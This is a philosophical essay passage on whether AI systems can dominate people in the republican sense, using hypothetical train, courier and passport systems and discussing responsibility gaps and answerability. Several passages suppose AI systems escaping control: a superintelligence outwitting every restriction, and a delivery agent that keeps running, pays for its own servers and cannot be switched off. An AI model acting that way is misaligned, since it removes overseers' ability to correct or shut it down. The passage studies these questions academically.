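### Restraint that comes from within

Pettit's general answer is that character makes no difference. In a passage from *On the People's Terms* (2012) that Simpson quotes, he says that even if he came to believe that interfering with someone was wrong, he might still prefer to do it, out of weakness, malice or "a will for evil". Only outside checks can contain his domination, by removing the option of interfering, replacing it with a less attractive one, or putting it "cognitively off the menu".

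Outside checks can deter interference without making it impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws against abuse in the home work by attaching risks and penalties to it. A violent man who fears prison may still be more likely to attack than a gentle man who fears nothing, so it can seem strange that only the first man's restraint counts as protection against domination. Republicans explain that his potential victims have some control over that restraint, because they can call the police and, as citizens, share control of the law. They have no comparable control over whether the gentle man stays gentle.

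But Pettit allows that an inner restraint can reduce domination if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. His example in a 2008 version of the idea was a phobia, which may leave someone unable to interfere. A conviction leaves them able to, because people can abandon or ignore their convictions.

Simpson describes a young Dalit, a member of a group that the caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. In the past, a crowd might have killed him for it. Now every villager sincerely rejects caste, and he pumps water without worrying. Simpson argues that by Pettit's standard the villagers' change of heart does not make him any freer, because their convictions don't make them unable to attack him. Pettit can reply that the villagers aren't organised to attack anyone, so there is no group to dominate him. The example still raises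 the question of how deep a change of heart must be to count as an inability.

In the later *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit says that an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how "psychologically congenial" it finds intrusion. Taken at face value, this means that a slaveholder who can hardly bear to hurt anyone dominates less than one who enjoys hurting people. This is hard to reconcile with Pettit's view that goodwill doesn't make anyone freer, unless he means a revulsion so strong that it starts to work like a phobia.

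In all these cases, Pettit discounts good character because the agent might come to prefer interference. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that could never come to prefer it.

### Three versions of one system

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its trains, and residents need a pass to travel. The system understands their requests and knows what it can do, and nobody can override it. It has never cancelled anyone's pass, but there are three possible explanations:

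- The **restrained system** could cancel any pass, but nothing it currently aims at gives it a reason to.
- The **fixed system** could send the same command, but its designers have made it incapable of ever wanting to cancel a pass.
- The **locked-out system** can't cancel a pass whatever it wants, because the machine that issues passes doesn't accept its commands.

The restrained system dominates the residents for the same reason the kindly slaveholder dominates the people he enslaves. The residents travel because the system lets them, even if engineers put the chance of a cancellation at one in a million. An example from the political theorist Ian Shapiro might seem to contradict this. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he attacks only black children. Many people would say that he dominates only the black children. A republican can answer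 that the other children are much better off but still depend on the bully's choice of victims. Anyone who rejects this answer and says that the restrained system doesn't dominate because it is so unlikely to act will struggle to explain why the kindly slaveholder does.

The fixed system is harder to classify. Simpson discusses a test that Niko Kolodny suggested on behalf of republicans. By this test, an agent dominates someone if it would succeed in interfering with them if it willed to, with everything else kept the same as far as possible. The fixed system would succeed in cancelling a pass if it willed to, so by this test it dominates the residents. Sparrow reasons similarly when he says we would be unfree as long as the machine could "eat" us if it wanted to.

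But the test involves imagining the fixed system without the limit that makes it different. Pettit doesn't let us imagine away the ignorance of the heir who has never heard of the man her uncle enslaved. If we must keep her ignorance in place when we ask what she can do, we should also keep the fixed system's inability to want something.

Pettit's exception for phobias is of limited help because he doesn't say which kind of phobia he means. A man who is terrified of water may badly want to row to an island but find that he can't get into the boat. His fear stops him from doing what he wants, so he is more like the locked-out system. Someone else may be so afraid that rowing never occurs to him as an option, and he is closer to the fixed system.

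The republican contrast between slaveholders and storms is a better guide. Unlike people under a slaveholder, the residents have no reason to placate the fixed system or to fear a change of mind. They don't depend on its decision, because it could never refuse their journeys, even if one could say that it permits them. So the fixed system probably doesn't dominate them, and if so, a dominator must at least be able to want to interfere.

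This assumes that the limit covers every cancellation, including well-meant ones, and that no one can remove it. A system that couldn't want to treat residents badly might still cancel a pass because it judged that someone would be better off at home. It would then have the same discretion as Luck's God. If an engineer can remove the limit and then direct the system, the residents are under the engineer's power.

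The verdict awkwardly implies that a slaveholder wouldn't dominate the people he enslaves if he were so good that he could no more want to interfere with them than most of us could want to torture a child. Republicans can reply that debt or danger could change almost anyone's kindness. The law would also still treat these people as property, so his creditors could seize them and his heirs could inherit them. They would therefore remain under the power of the state that enforced this law. But a republican who insists that the man himself dominates them must also say that the fixed system dominates.

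The locked-out system has no power over anyone's travel. Even if it detested the residents and kept sending commands that the pass machine ignored, they wouldn't need its permission to go anywhere. Someone might connect it to the pass machine next year, but until that happens the residents aren't under its power, because Pettit's distinction in the café example between having a power and possibly acquiring one applies here too.

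The line is less clear when an agent can acquire the power by its own efforts. The locked-out system can already cancel passes at will if it only has to enter a password it knows, but probably not if it would first have to discover a flaw that nobody knows about. Pettit faces a similar difficulty with citizens who control their government through established procedures. He accepts that they might use these procedures to impose a new constitution, as happened in the United States in 1787, and even to persecute a minority. But he says this is only a power they might come to have. A critic could answer that people who have replaced one constitution already know how to do it again.

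The fixed system might also change if it can rewrite its own goals. It might accidentally give itself a desire to cancel passes while trying to run the trains more efficiently, though it would never do so deliberately. On Pettit's distinction, it would begin to dominate the residents only once it had that desire.

External restrictions may not be able to deny a superintelligence power over people. Sparrow's argument assumes that such a system could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If it could get around every restriction whenever it chose, it would already have the power the restrictions were meant to deny it, and only a limit on what it could want would keep it from dominating people.

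## Domination where no one is responsible for the outcome

When nobody can control an AI system, it can be hard to find anyone to blame for what it does. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an automated system causes harm and we can't fairly hold any person or organisation responsible. If only responsible agents can dominate, people under such a system might not count as dominated, because nobody is responsible for what it does. Yet some writers on AI conclude nearly the opposite, that responsibility gaps are one of the things that make domination possible.

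### How learning machines might leave nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who uses a machine as its manual describes answers for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer answers for them instead. Either way, we hold responsible whoever had control. His argument then goes roughly like this:

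1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't predict or control everything it does.
3. So they lack enough control over some of the harm it causes.
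4. So we can't fairly hold any of them responsible for that harm.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible level, but it could not have predicted this failure. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns this way has to make mistakes.

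The step from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of responsibility is the weakest. The manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes strand somebody, even though it couldn't foresee whom or when. Matthias accepts in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate matter. List denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators, but he still thinks responsibility gaps are possible, because a system might do harm even when everyone involved takes proper care.

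Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to try:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
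- The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
- The aircraft can't be responsible unless we could punish it, and we can't punish something that is unable to suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. His argument about the aircraft itself depends on linking responsibility to suffering. Anyone who agrees with Pettit that companies can be fit to be held responsible will doubt that link, because companies presumably don't suffer either. But to be responsible, the aircraft would still have to grasp moral reasons and act on them, and Sparrow could say that a machine might choose targets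 very skilfully without that ability. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them fully but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves.

### What can be missing when nobody is responsible

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, by Danaher, argues that when robots cause harm, the law can arrange compensation fairly easily, but punishment is harder. The law can make manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault, or set up an insurance fund. Danaher cites experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley in which people matched punishments to how blameworthy the offender was, even when they said they cared more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment. But robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve it, and their makers will often be large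 teams whose members each contributed a little to a harm none of them foresaw.

A strict retributivist could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this as an account of what retributivists care about, but he worries that people will still want to punish someone and will find a scapegoat.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem further:

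| Type of gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A private contractor can't or won't say why its system went wrong in allocating welfare benefits |
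| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

They point out that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations have long produced outcomes to which many people contribute but for which no one seems blameworthy. AI adds more contributors and makes the process harder to understand.

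The public accountability gap has the most to do with domination. Case workers who met citizens in person used to have a lot of discretion over benefits. Automation has shifted discretion from them to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who prepare the data. Citizens rarely know who these people are. Even if every decision turned out well, these people would have gained power over citizens who could not question them.

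### Replies to the gap arguments

Some philosophers deny that technology creates any responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough for new kinds of machine. Kiener (2025) goes further, arguing that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. In the lift case, the responsible agents might include the engineer who left out an intercom and the landlord who ignored earlier complaints.

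Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about whether we blame people because they are already responsible, or whether they count as responsible because of how our practices of blame work. If responsibility depends on our practices, we can close a gap by changing them. But if it depends on facts about control and knowledge, extending the practices might only lead us to blame people who don't deserve it.

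Others doubt that responsibility gaps matter much. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say more clearly when gaps arise and why we should worry about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They suggest we might accept the same of machines if their makers keep the risks as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for AI is still in dispute.

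In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because, when every option is terrible, letting a machine choose can spare people a heavy burden. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it might use software for this reason. The gap would be a relief to the doctors, but the patients couldn't learn from it who can change the software's priorities.

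Another response is to have someone volunteer to fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. In work on medical AI, Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that those involved take on some responsibility for harms that were not strictly their fault.

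List would have regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system was itself fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives took full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance. He wants to stop companies from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

These proposals make sure someone answers for the harm, but they don't necessarily change who has power over whom. Matthias seems to have come to see the two problems as connected. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

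### One courier under three arrangements

A courier delivers meals and depends on the work to pay her rent. Each month she has a 2 per cent chance of a suspension, with no appeal. If the months are independent, her chance of at least one suspension in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or a little over one in five. This risk is the same under each of three arrangements:

- **A dispatcher** suspends whichever couriers he likes, for any reason or none.
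- **Rule-based software** suspends any courier who meets certain conditions, such as three late deliveries in a week. The firm can rewrite the conditions whenever it wants.
- **A learning agent** tries to keep deliveries on time and works out for itself whom to suspend. It knows what it can do to couriers, in the sense that it uses this information in its decisions, and it can warn them and take their replies into account. Nobody can foresee its individual decisions, and by the time anyone could reverse one, the courier would have missed her rent.

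On a view that counts only the likelihood of interference, she is equally free in all three cases. On a republican view, her freedom also depends on whose power she is under, and that depends on what a dominator must be like. The learning agent needs two rows because the firm may or may not still be able to change how the agent works. We assume here that the firm is fit to be held responsible and the agent isn't.

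| What decides on suspensions | Who dominates if a dominator must be fit to be held responsible | Who dominates if a functional will is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher | The dispatcher | The dispatcher |
| Rule-based software | The firm | The firm |
| A learning agent that the firm can retrain or replace | The firm | The firm and the agent |
| A learning agent that nobody can control | Nobody | The agent |

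If the firm could overrule the dispatcher, both would dominate the courier. Anyone who doubts that a firm can be responsible could name its managers as the dominators instead. The software never counts as a dominator because it only checks conditions and doesn't pursue a goal. If the firm locked the rules so that no one could ever change them, there would be no dominator on either view, though the courier might still have good reason to hate them.

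The size of the risk doesn't explain any of these results. Icy roads might be just as likely to make her lose the work, but they wouldn't dominate her.

In the third row, the firm can't decide that this courier will lose her account today, but it can change the agent's goal or replace the agent with a harsher one. Similarly, a slaveholder who leaves discipline to an overseer may not know whom the overseer will punish, but he can give the overseer new orders or dismiss him. The people he enslaves have reason to fear both men, so it isn't strange for the courier to have two dominators, the firm and the agent.

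On both views, the courier is dominated in the third row, but the views differ about who the dominator is. The fourth row is the only one where they differ about whether the courier is dominated at all. Someone who thinks that firms will always keep control of their systems could therefore consider the dispute practically unimportant.

### Blame for a suspension and power over a courier

Suppose the firm can still retrain the agent. One morning the agent suspends the courier because a rare satellite fault made her appear to be miles off her route. The firm had tested the agent carefully, and no one could have foreseen the mistake, so there may be nobody to blame for the suspension. But that afternoon the managers could set the agent to suspend anyone who had talked to a union organiser, and the courier would have no way to stop them. Although the firm is blameless for the morning's suspension,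 it dominates her because it has this power over her.

The dispatcher example shows that domination doesn't require a responsibility gap. If the dispatcher suspends the courier out of spite, he is clearly to blame. If he never suspends anyone, there is no harm to answer for, but she can still work only with his permission.

A responsibility gap can also exist without domination. Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. If he is right that neither its operator nor its programmer is responsible for the loss, there is a gap, but the vehicle had no power over anyone's choices.

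Responsibility gaps concern blame for what has happened, while domination concerns power that someone holds now. If the child soldiers in Sparrow's comparison ran a checkpoint, it might be wrong to blame them for what they did there. But villagers would still need their permission to pass, just as an insane autocrat's subjects depend on his decisions.

Responsibility gaps can still make domination worse, because fear of blame or a lawsuit helps restrain powerful people. A firm has less to fear from using its power badly if it can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen a suspension. List's transfer of liability would help here, but how much depends on who controls it. Couriers gain some control over the firm if they can bring claims themselves and the payments are large enough to change its behaviour. They gain money at best if the firm decides which suspensions were wrongful or treats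 the payments as an ordinary business cost.

The same is true when someone volunteers to take responsibility. If a chief executive sincerely promised to take the blame for every mistake the agent makes, the courier would have someone to be angry at, but she would have no more say over whether she works next month.

### Firms that dominate through algorithms

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, which covers ride-hailing and food delivery, James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad give the most direct account of the courier's situation. They argue that some algorithms make new relationships of domination possible by sustaining a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. On this account, the dominators are people who use the algorithm as a means, so a theorist who thinks that dominators must be conscious and responsible can accept all of it.

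Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning in general. People who apply for a loan depend on the bank and on those who build its software, which gives both power over the applicants. Because the software is opaque and keeps learning, it is often unclear whom an applicant could hold to account, or on what grounds. Maas concludes that this power is unaccountable and so creates a potential for domination. How serious it is depends on whether applicants can go to another bank, how badly they need the loan, and whether anyone has to answer for the result.

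This argument relies on responsibility gaps more than it needs to. If the bank replaced its software with a loan officer who explained every refusal but could refuse anyone he liked, the gap would disappear, but the applicants would be no less dominated because they still couldn't control the power over them. Opaque software is only one reason they might lack that control.

It is also unclear who holds the power. Maas admits that any one contributor's influence may be negligible, but answers that the contributors wield power taken together. On Lovett and Pettit's view, though, people who have an effect together don't necessarily form an agent. The programmers who wrote free software that the bank uses have never coordinated with its managers, and can't jointly decide to refuse anyone a loan. The bank can, so it is a better candidate for the dominator, even though the programmers helped give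 it the means.

In later work, Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, describes a relation of arbitrary power between the AI system itself and the person subject to it, on the grounds that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on systems that ineffective regulation leaves unaccountable. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, says that people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account. For most current software, such as a model that only sorts loan applicants, it seems more accurate to call the company the dominator, since it can change the model or ignore its results. Calling the system the dominator makes sense only if it has a will, as the courier's learning agent does.

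Whether a firm dominates through an algorithm depends on how much control the firm has kept, and it can lose control in stages. If it can't foresee individual suspensions but can retrain the agent, it still has power over the terms on which couriers work. If it can only switch the agent off, its power is much cruder. It could put every courier out of work by closing the service, but only the agent could suspend one and spare the rest.

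A firm might eventually lose even the ability to switch its agent off. Suppose the founders dissolve the company but leave the agent running. It pays for its own servers out of delivery fees, and nobody has the passwords any more. The courier no longer works under any owners or managers, so Muldoon and Raekstad's account doesn't apply. The courier may notice no change, like the tenants whose letting company replaced its staff with software. But someone who thinks a dominator must be responsible has to say that the domination ended when the last password was lost.

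### Whether rulers could end domination by handing power to machines

The last row of the courier example brings back the objection that, if dominators must be responsible, a government could end domination by automating its decisions. Suppose a president who can cancel anyone's passport hands this power to a learning agent that can't understand moral reasons, and ensures that no one, including himself, can influence or remove it. If only agents fit to be held responsible can dominate, this protects citizens from domination as much as giving them control of the passport office would.

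The reply that rulers still dominate people through the machine is a good answer to a government that claims to have freed its citizens merely by automating its offices. It does not answer the objection in cases where the government no longer controls the machine, which could happen by accident or on purpose.

Defenders of the requirement can also say that the citizens have a complaint against the president for setting up the system. They do, but it is about something he did in the past. A king who abdicates in favour of a son he knows to be insane deserves blame for what his subjects later suffer, but they are now under the son's power, and would still be if the king died the next day. Someone can be responsible for creating a power without holding it, so blaming the president doesn't show who dominates the citizens now.

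A harder reply is that the objection also applies to the rival view. If a dominator needs a functional will, the president could end domination by giving the power to something without one, such as a lottery that cancels 2 per cent of passports every year and that nobody can rig or stop. The citizens would have no more control over their passports than before. Any theory that says what a dominator must be like seems to let rulers end domination by giving their power to something that doesn't fit the description.

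But the lottery and the learning agent put citizens in different positions. Nothing citizens say or do can affect the draw, so the lottery is like the ice on the courier's route. The learning agent responds to what they do, so they have reason to try to please it. Republicans already distinguish slaveholders from storms in this way, so they can consistently accept that the lottery would end domination while denying that the learning agent would. Citizens could still object to the lottery because it is unfair and benefits nobody.

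## Who can be asked to end domination by an unanswerable system

If citizens' passports depend on a machine that nobody controls, it isn't clear whom they could complain to, because the machine can't grasp a moral objection and the president who installed it can no longer change it. An agent is answerable if people can ask it for reasons, and it can give them and change course when people object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as a complaint against other people. If that is right, and a complaint needs someone who can hear it, perhaps an unanswerable machine can't dominate anyone.

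### The argument from complaints

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if they did it by accident while trying to help him as if they did it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt in a way he won't resent the accident. He uses the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to how others regard us, and argues that they reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill. People have these attitudes in response to indifference as well as to good or ill will, as Mason (2013) explains in *Attitudes, Reactive*.

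Strawson separates two kinds of plea that can remove resentment. If someone steps on our hand because they were pushed or didn't know it was there, we can still demand goodwill from them, and they haven't failed to show it. If the person is a small child or severely deranged, we tend to drop the demand and see them as someone to manage, treat or avoid. Strawson says we can fight such a person, talk to them and even negotiate with them, but we can't reason with them.

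Stephen Darwall developed the idea of a demand. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that it hurts, which gives anybody a reason to help. You could also demand that they get off, as someone with the authority to say who may stand on it. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) quote his evidence that indignation contains such a demand. Indignation weakens if we learn that the other person couldn't have known what they were doing, but not if we learn that confronting them would only provoke them. Darwall adds that when we hold people responsible, we assume that they could make the same demand of themselves.

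Building on this, Gary Watson saw resentment as the beginning of a kind of communication, because although we often keep it to ourselves, its most direct expression would be to confront the other person with a complaint. On this view, we exempt small children from such demands because they can't yet understand them.

Rainer Forst applies similar ideas to politics through his right to justification. People who live under a power can ask for reasons that hold for everyone affected and that don't let one side claim what it denies the other. A system that can neither give nor receive reasons seems to fall outside this relationship.

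Someone could combine these ideas into an argument about dominators:

1. To be dominated is to have a complaint.
2. A complaint is a demand that someone addresses to somebody else.
3. A demand makes sense only if its addressee can understand and respond to it.
4. The right addressee for a complaint about domination is the dominator.
5. So only an agent that can understand and respond to demands can dominate.

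Strawson, Darwall and Watson were writing about responsibility, and the fourth step is what turns their ideas into a conclusion about domination.

### Whether the dominator is the one to ask

The fourth step assumes that people should address a complaint to whoever it is about, but often they should address it to someone else. A woman whose neighbour's dog has bitten her, for example, complains about the dog to the neighbour.

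The same thing happens when the dominator is an ordinary adult, so the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with a dog, which a defender may reject. The kindly slaveholder who couldn't legally free anyone could understand any complaint from the people he enslaved, but a demand to end his power over them had to go to the legislature. So "this man dominates me" doesn't imply "I can ask this man to end it", even when he can listen.

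Frederick Douglass addressed both kinds of audience. In 1848 he published an open letter to Thomas Auld, who had enslaved him, asking what had become of Douglass's brother and sisters. Four years later he told an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July meant to people who were still enslaved. That speech, addressed to his fellow citizens, was as much a complaint about the power of slaveholders as the letter was.

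People can ask a dominator for leniency if it can take in a request and respond to it, but asking for a justification requires one that understands moral reasons. The subjects of an insane autocrat can bargain with him but can't reason with him, which is how Strawson describes our dealings with people from whom we no longer demand goodwill. Republicans object to people having to bargain for what they should be able to do anyway, so it would be odd if leaving his subjects no option but to bargain meant that a ruler didn't dominate them.

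A defender of the argument could fall back on the weaker claim that people are dominated only if somebody, not necessarily the dominator, can hear their complaint and act on it. For an automated system, that somebody might be the system itself, the people who build, use or license it, or the political community.

### Complaining to the system

Björnsson and Hess argue that a company's inability to feel guilt is a weaker objection to making demands of it than it seems. On their account, people who feel guilty believe that they are to blame and keep their attention on that fact. They are disposed to apologise, compensate their victims and change their ways, at least partly because they are responsible and not just because it benefits them. Björnsson and Hess then ask whether something in a company could play the same role.

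Their example is Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals. A rival accuses it of polluting a river, a hasty internal investigation supports the accusation, and the board votes that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, gives money to environmental causes and begins to assess the damage before a clean-up. No employee has to believe the company did anything wrong. If a fuller investigation then finds the pollution came from the rival's plant, Acme may withdraw its apologies and publicly blame the rival. They count this as a working equivalent of indignation.

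Acme's apologies may be sincere, even if a cynic will say that it only wants to protect its reputation. It may have a settled policy of apologising when it causes harm, and may follow it even when this is expensive. Björnsson and Hess accept that Acme might have adopted the policy partly to look good. People may have acquired their sense of guilt through evolution or upbringing for similarly self-interested reasons, and their apologies can still be sincere.

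Some victims also want the wrongdoer's guilt to be painful. Björnsson and Hess reply that when a company tries to change its values, it comes into conflict with its own habits, which disrupts it in a way it wants to avoid. That is unlikely to satisfy a victim who wants the wrongdoer to suffer, though one who mainly wants a polluted river cleaned up has less reason to object.

Nothing on their list explicitly requires human members, so a machine might meet it too. Suppose the courier whom a satellite fault placed miles off her route explains this to the learning agent that suspended her. If the agent apologises only because apologies stop couriers from quitting, it has merely learned how to manage her. It would have something closer to guilt if it:

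- accepted that it had treated her unfairly;
- restored her account and paid for her lost shifts, even at some cost to its delivery targets;
- looked for other couriers who had suffered from the same fault.

Engineers could try to tell the difference by putting the agent in situations where apologising brought it no advantage.

The step from companies to machines is still uncertain. Acme relies on its members to tell it how to react when it has caused harm, and Björnsson and Hess suggest that it could hire people with a good practical understanding of guilt. A machine may have learned a lot from human writing about guilt, but it may have nobody to consult about a hard case. Björnsson and Hess also argue only for a conditional conclusion, that if companies can be rational agents because of how they function, they can have equivalents of guilt for the same reason. They acknowledge that some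 readers will find this so implausible that they reject corporate agency instead, and those readers will presumably reject machine agency too.

Even a machine that could take a complaint seriously might leave the courier under its power. She could reason with it, and it might put right what it had done, but it would still decide whether she worked next week.

### Criticism without resentment

Most automated systems that make decisions about people have nothing like guilt. Sparks and Jayaram generally welcome automation in government, but they suspect that almost anyone would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They suggest people feel this unease because they can criticise an automated system but can't aptly resent it. A prisoner can say that the system is inaccurate or badly designed, but resentment concerns the quality of someone's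 will, and Sparks and Jayaram hold that ordinary automated systems have no will.

Sparks and Jayaram consider two other explanations. The first starts from Aristotle's idea that citizens of a democracy rule and are ruled in turn. A machine never has to live under its own decisions, but most judges never become defendants either. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson propose instead that the judge and the defendant must be able to see that their roles could have been reversed. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a society that picks children at random and makes them rulers for life. Anyone could have been a ruler, yet it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as democratic.

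Sparks and Jayaram think it may matter that the person who judges and the person who faces judgment can reverse roles. An official evaluates a citizen, and the citizen can blame the official in return. Because officials are sensitive to blame, citizens have some influence over how the law applies to them. Sparks and Jayaram contrast this with a caste system, where the lower castes are not allowed to blame the upper castes for anything. They also describe a marriage in which the partners share decisions equally and can contest them, but neither is open to the other's resentment. Such a marriage seems to lack something essential.

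The comparison with caste is weaker than the one with marriage. A caste system is insulting because the people it puts beyond reproach could understand reproach. People aren't insulted when they can't blame something that doesn't understand reproach, such as a river. Automation would come closer to the insult of caste if it put human officials beyond reproach, and Sparks and Jayaram give some reason to fear this. The further designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say that they couldn't have foreseen it. Whether this is true or a poor excuse, the prisoner has trouble finding anyone who will feel the full force of the blame.

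Being able to make an official feel guilty is also a doubtful protection against domination. Whether a defendant's resentment moves a judge depends on the judge, and some defendants will be much better at appealing to his conscience than others. Sparks and Jayaram point out that spouses have long cared about each other's resentment in marriages that involved extreme domination. They aren't sure how much people would lose if they could only criticise the systems that judge them, since society isn't like a marriage. Their argument gives us a reason to keep some human officials, but people could lack that relationship with officials without being dominated.

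### Complaining to the people behind the system

The people who build, use or license a system can understand complaints about it, and what it makes sense to ask of each of them depends on what they can still do. A developer may be able to retrain the system. The firm that uses it may be able to overrule its decisions, and a regulator may be able to withdraw its licence.

A responsibility gap need not stop us from asking someone to end the domination. An engineer who joined the delivery firm last week isn't to blame for a suspension that the learning agent ordered last month, but if she has the password, the courier can ask her to reverse it. To ask for someone's help, we only have to show that they can give it, even if they did nothing that would justify blame.

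It can still be hard to find the right person to ask. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, discuss subcontracting in German food delivery. If a courier complains to the subcontractor that pays her, it might say that the platform's app makes the decisions, and the platform might then say that she doesn't work for it. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, has suggested requiring platforms to employ delivery workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher think this would help.

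People who still control a system may be dominators themselves, in which case the courier is complaining to the people who dominate her. If they have lost control, they may owe her compensation, information about how the system works, or an attempt to regain control, but she can't sensibly demand that they simply end the domination.

### Complaining to the political community

Republicans think a state should protect everyone from private domination, whether or not the state helped cause it. A state may be able to seize a company's servers or cut off their electricity. It can also leave a machine running but stop its decisions from having the same effect. The passport machine has power over travel only because border guards and airlines turn away people whose passports it has cancelled. If the legislature told them to accept other documents, people could still travel after the machine cancelled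 their passports. Similarly, a decent income for people out of work would weaken the learning agent's power over the courier without any change to its software.

This gives citizens a reason to complain to people who had no part in building the machine. Border guards help maintain its power whenever they act on its decisions. But a guard who let travellers through on her own might lose her job, so it makes more sense to approach the legislature, which can change the rule for all guards.

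A political community can receive a complaint only if it has some way to consider the complaint and decide what to do. Parliaments and courts do this for a state. Millions of unorganised people can't answer as a body, although anyone can ask them individually to vote, go on strike or help set up an institution that could act. A state strong enough to take over the passport machine might replace it as the dominator if its citizens don't control it.

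### When nobody can act

Suppose no state can reach the machine's servers, and border guards can't ignore its decisions because it controls the gates. Then no one could end its power, even if asked. The weaker version of the argument from complaints implies that such a machine would dominate nobody.

The weaker claim implausibly makes domination depend on strangers. Suppose a band of child soldiers has taken over a remote valley. They are too young to understand what they are doing, their commanders are dead, and nobody outside can get in. By the weaker claim, the villagers are not dominated. If a neighbouring country then bought helicopters that could cross the mountains, the villagers would have someone to ask for help, and so they would become dominated, though nothing in the valley had changed. It is more natural to say that the children dominated the villagers all along and that the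 villagers now have someone to ask for help.

When nobody can help, people have no one who can meet their demand to end the machine's domination now, but the rest of their claim still holds. Their domination explains why they have to study the machine's habits and try to please it. It also means that a gentler machine would not make them free, and it gives everyone else a reason not to build another one. If somebody later finds a way to intervene, the people under the machine's power can ask them to do so.

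Someone who thinks every right corresponds to somebody's duty may object that nobody in this situation is failing in a duty. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone is still wronging the citizens, and on a moralised theory of domination it may also mean that they are not dominated. But on a definition like Pettit's, they are dominated if they live under another agent's unchecked power.

### Being answerable and being checked

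An agent can be answerable to people who have no control over it, and people can control a system that understands nothing they say.

| | The people under the power control it | The people under the power don't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **It can understand and answer complaints** | A council that explains its decisions, which courts can overturn, and whose members voters can remove | A king who hears every petition and explains his reasons but always has the last word |
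| **It can't understand complaints** | Benefits software whose decisions claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal, and which voters can have switched off | The passport machine |

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, makes a similar separation. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Rost treats the ability to correct a system or shut it down as a separate requirement, and adds that overseers must be capable of using it. Being able to shut a system down is of little use to overseers who can't tell when they should. Rost worries that people would be in this position under a superintelligent system, which would understand them much better than they understood it.

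People can contest a decision more easily when they know the reasons for it, so answerability can make a check more effective. But the reasons don't always have to come from the system. A tribunal can compare a benefits decision with the claimant's payslips and reverse it without finding out how the software reached it.

A check that only a manager can use may prevent some bad decisions, but it makes the courier depend on the manager as well as on the learning agent.

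### The Platform Work Directive

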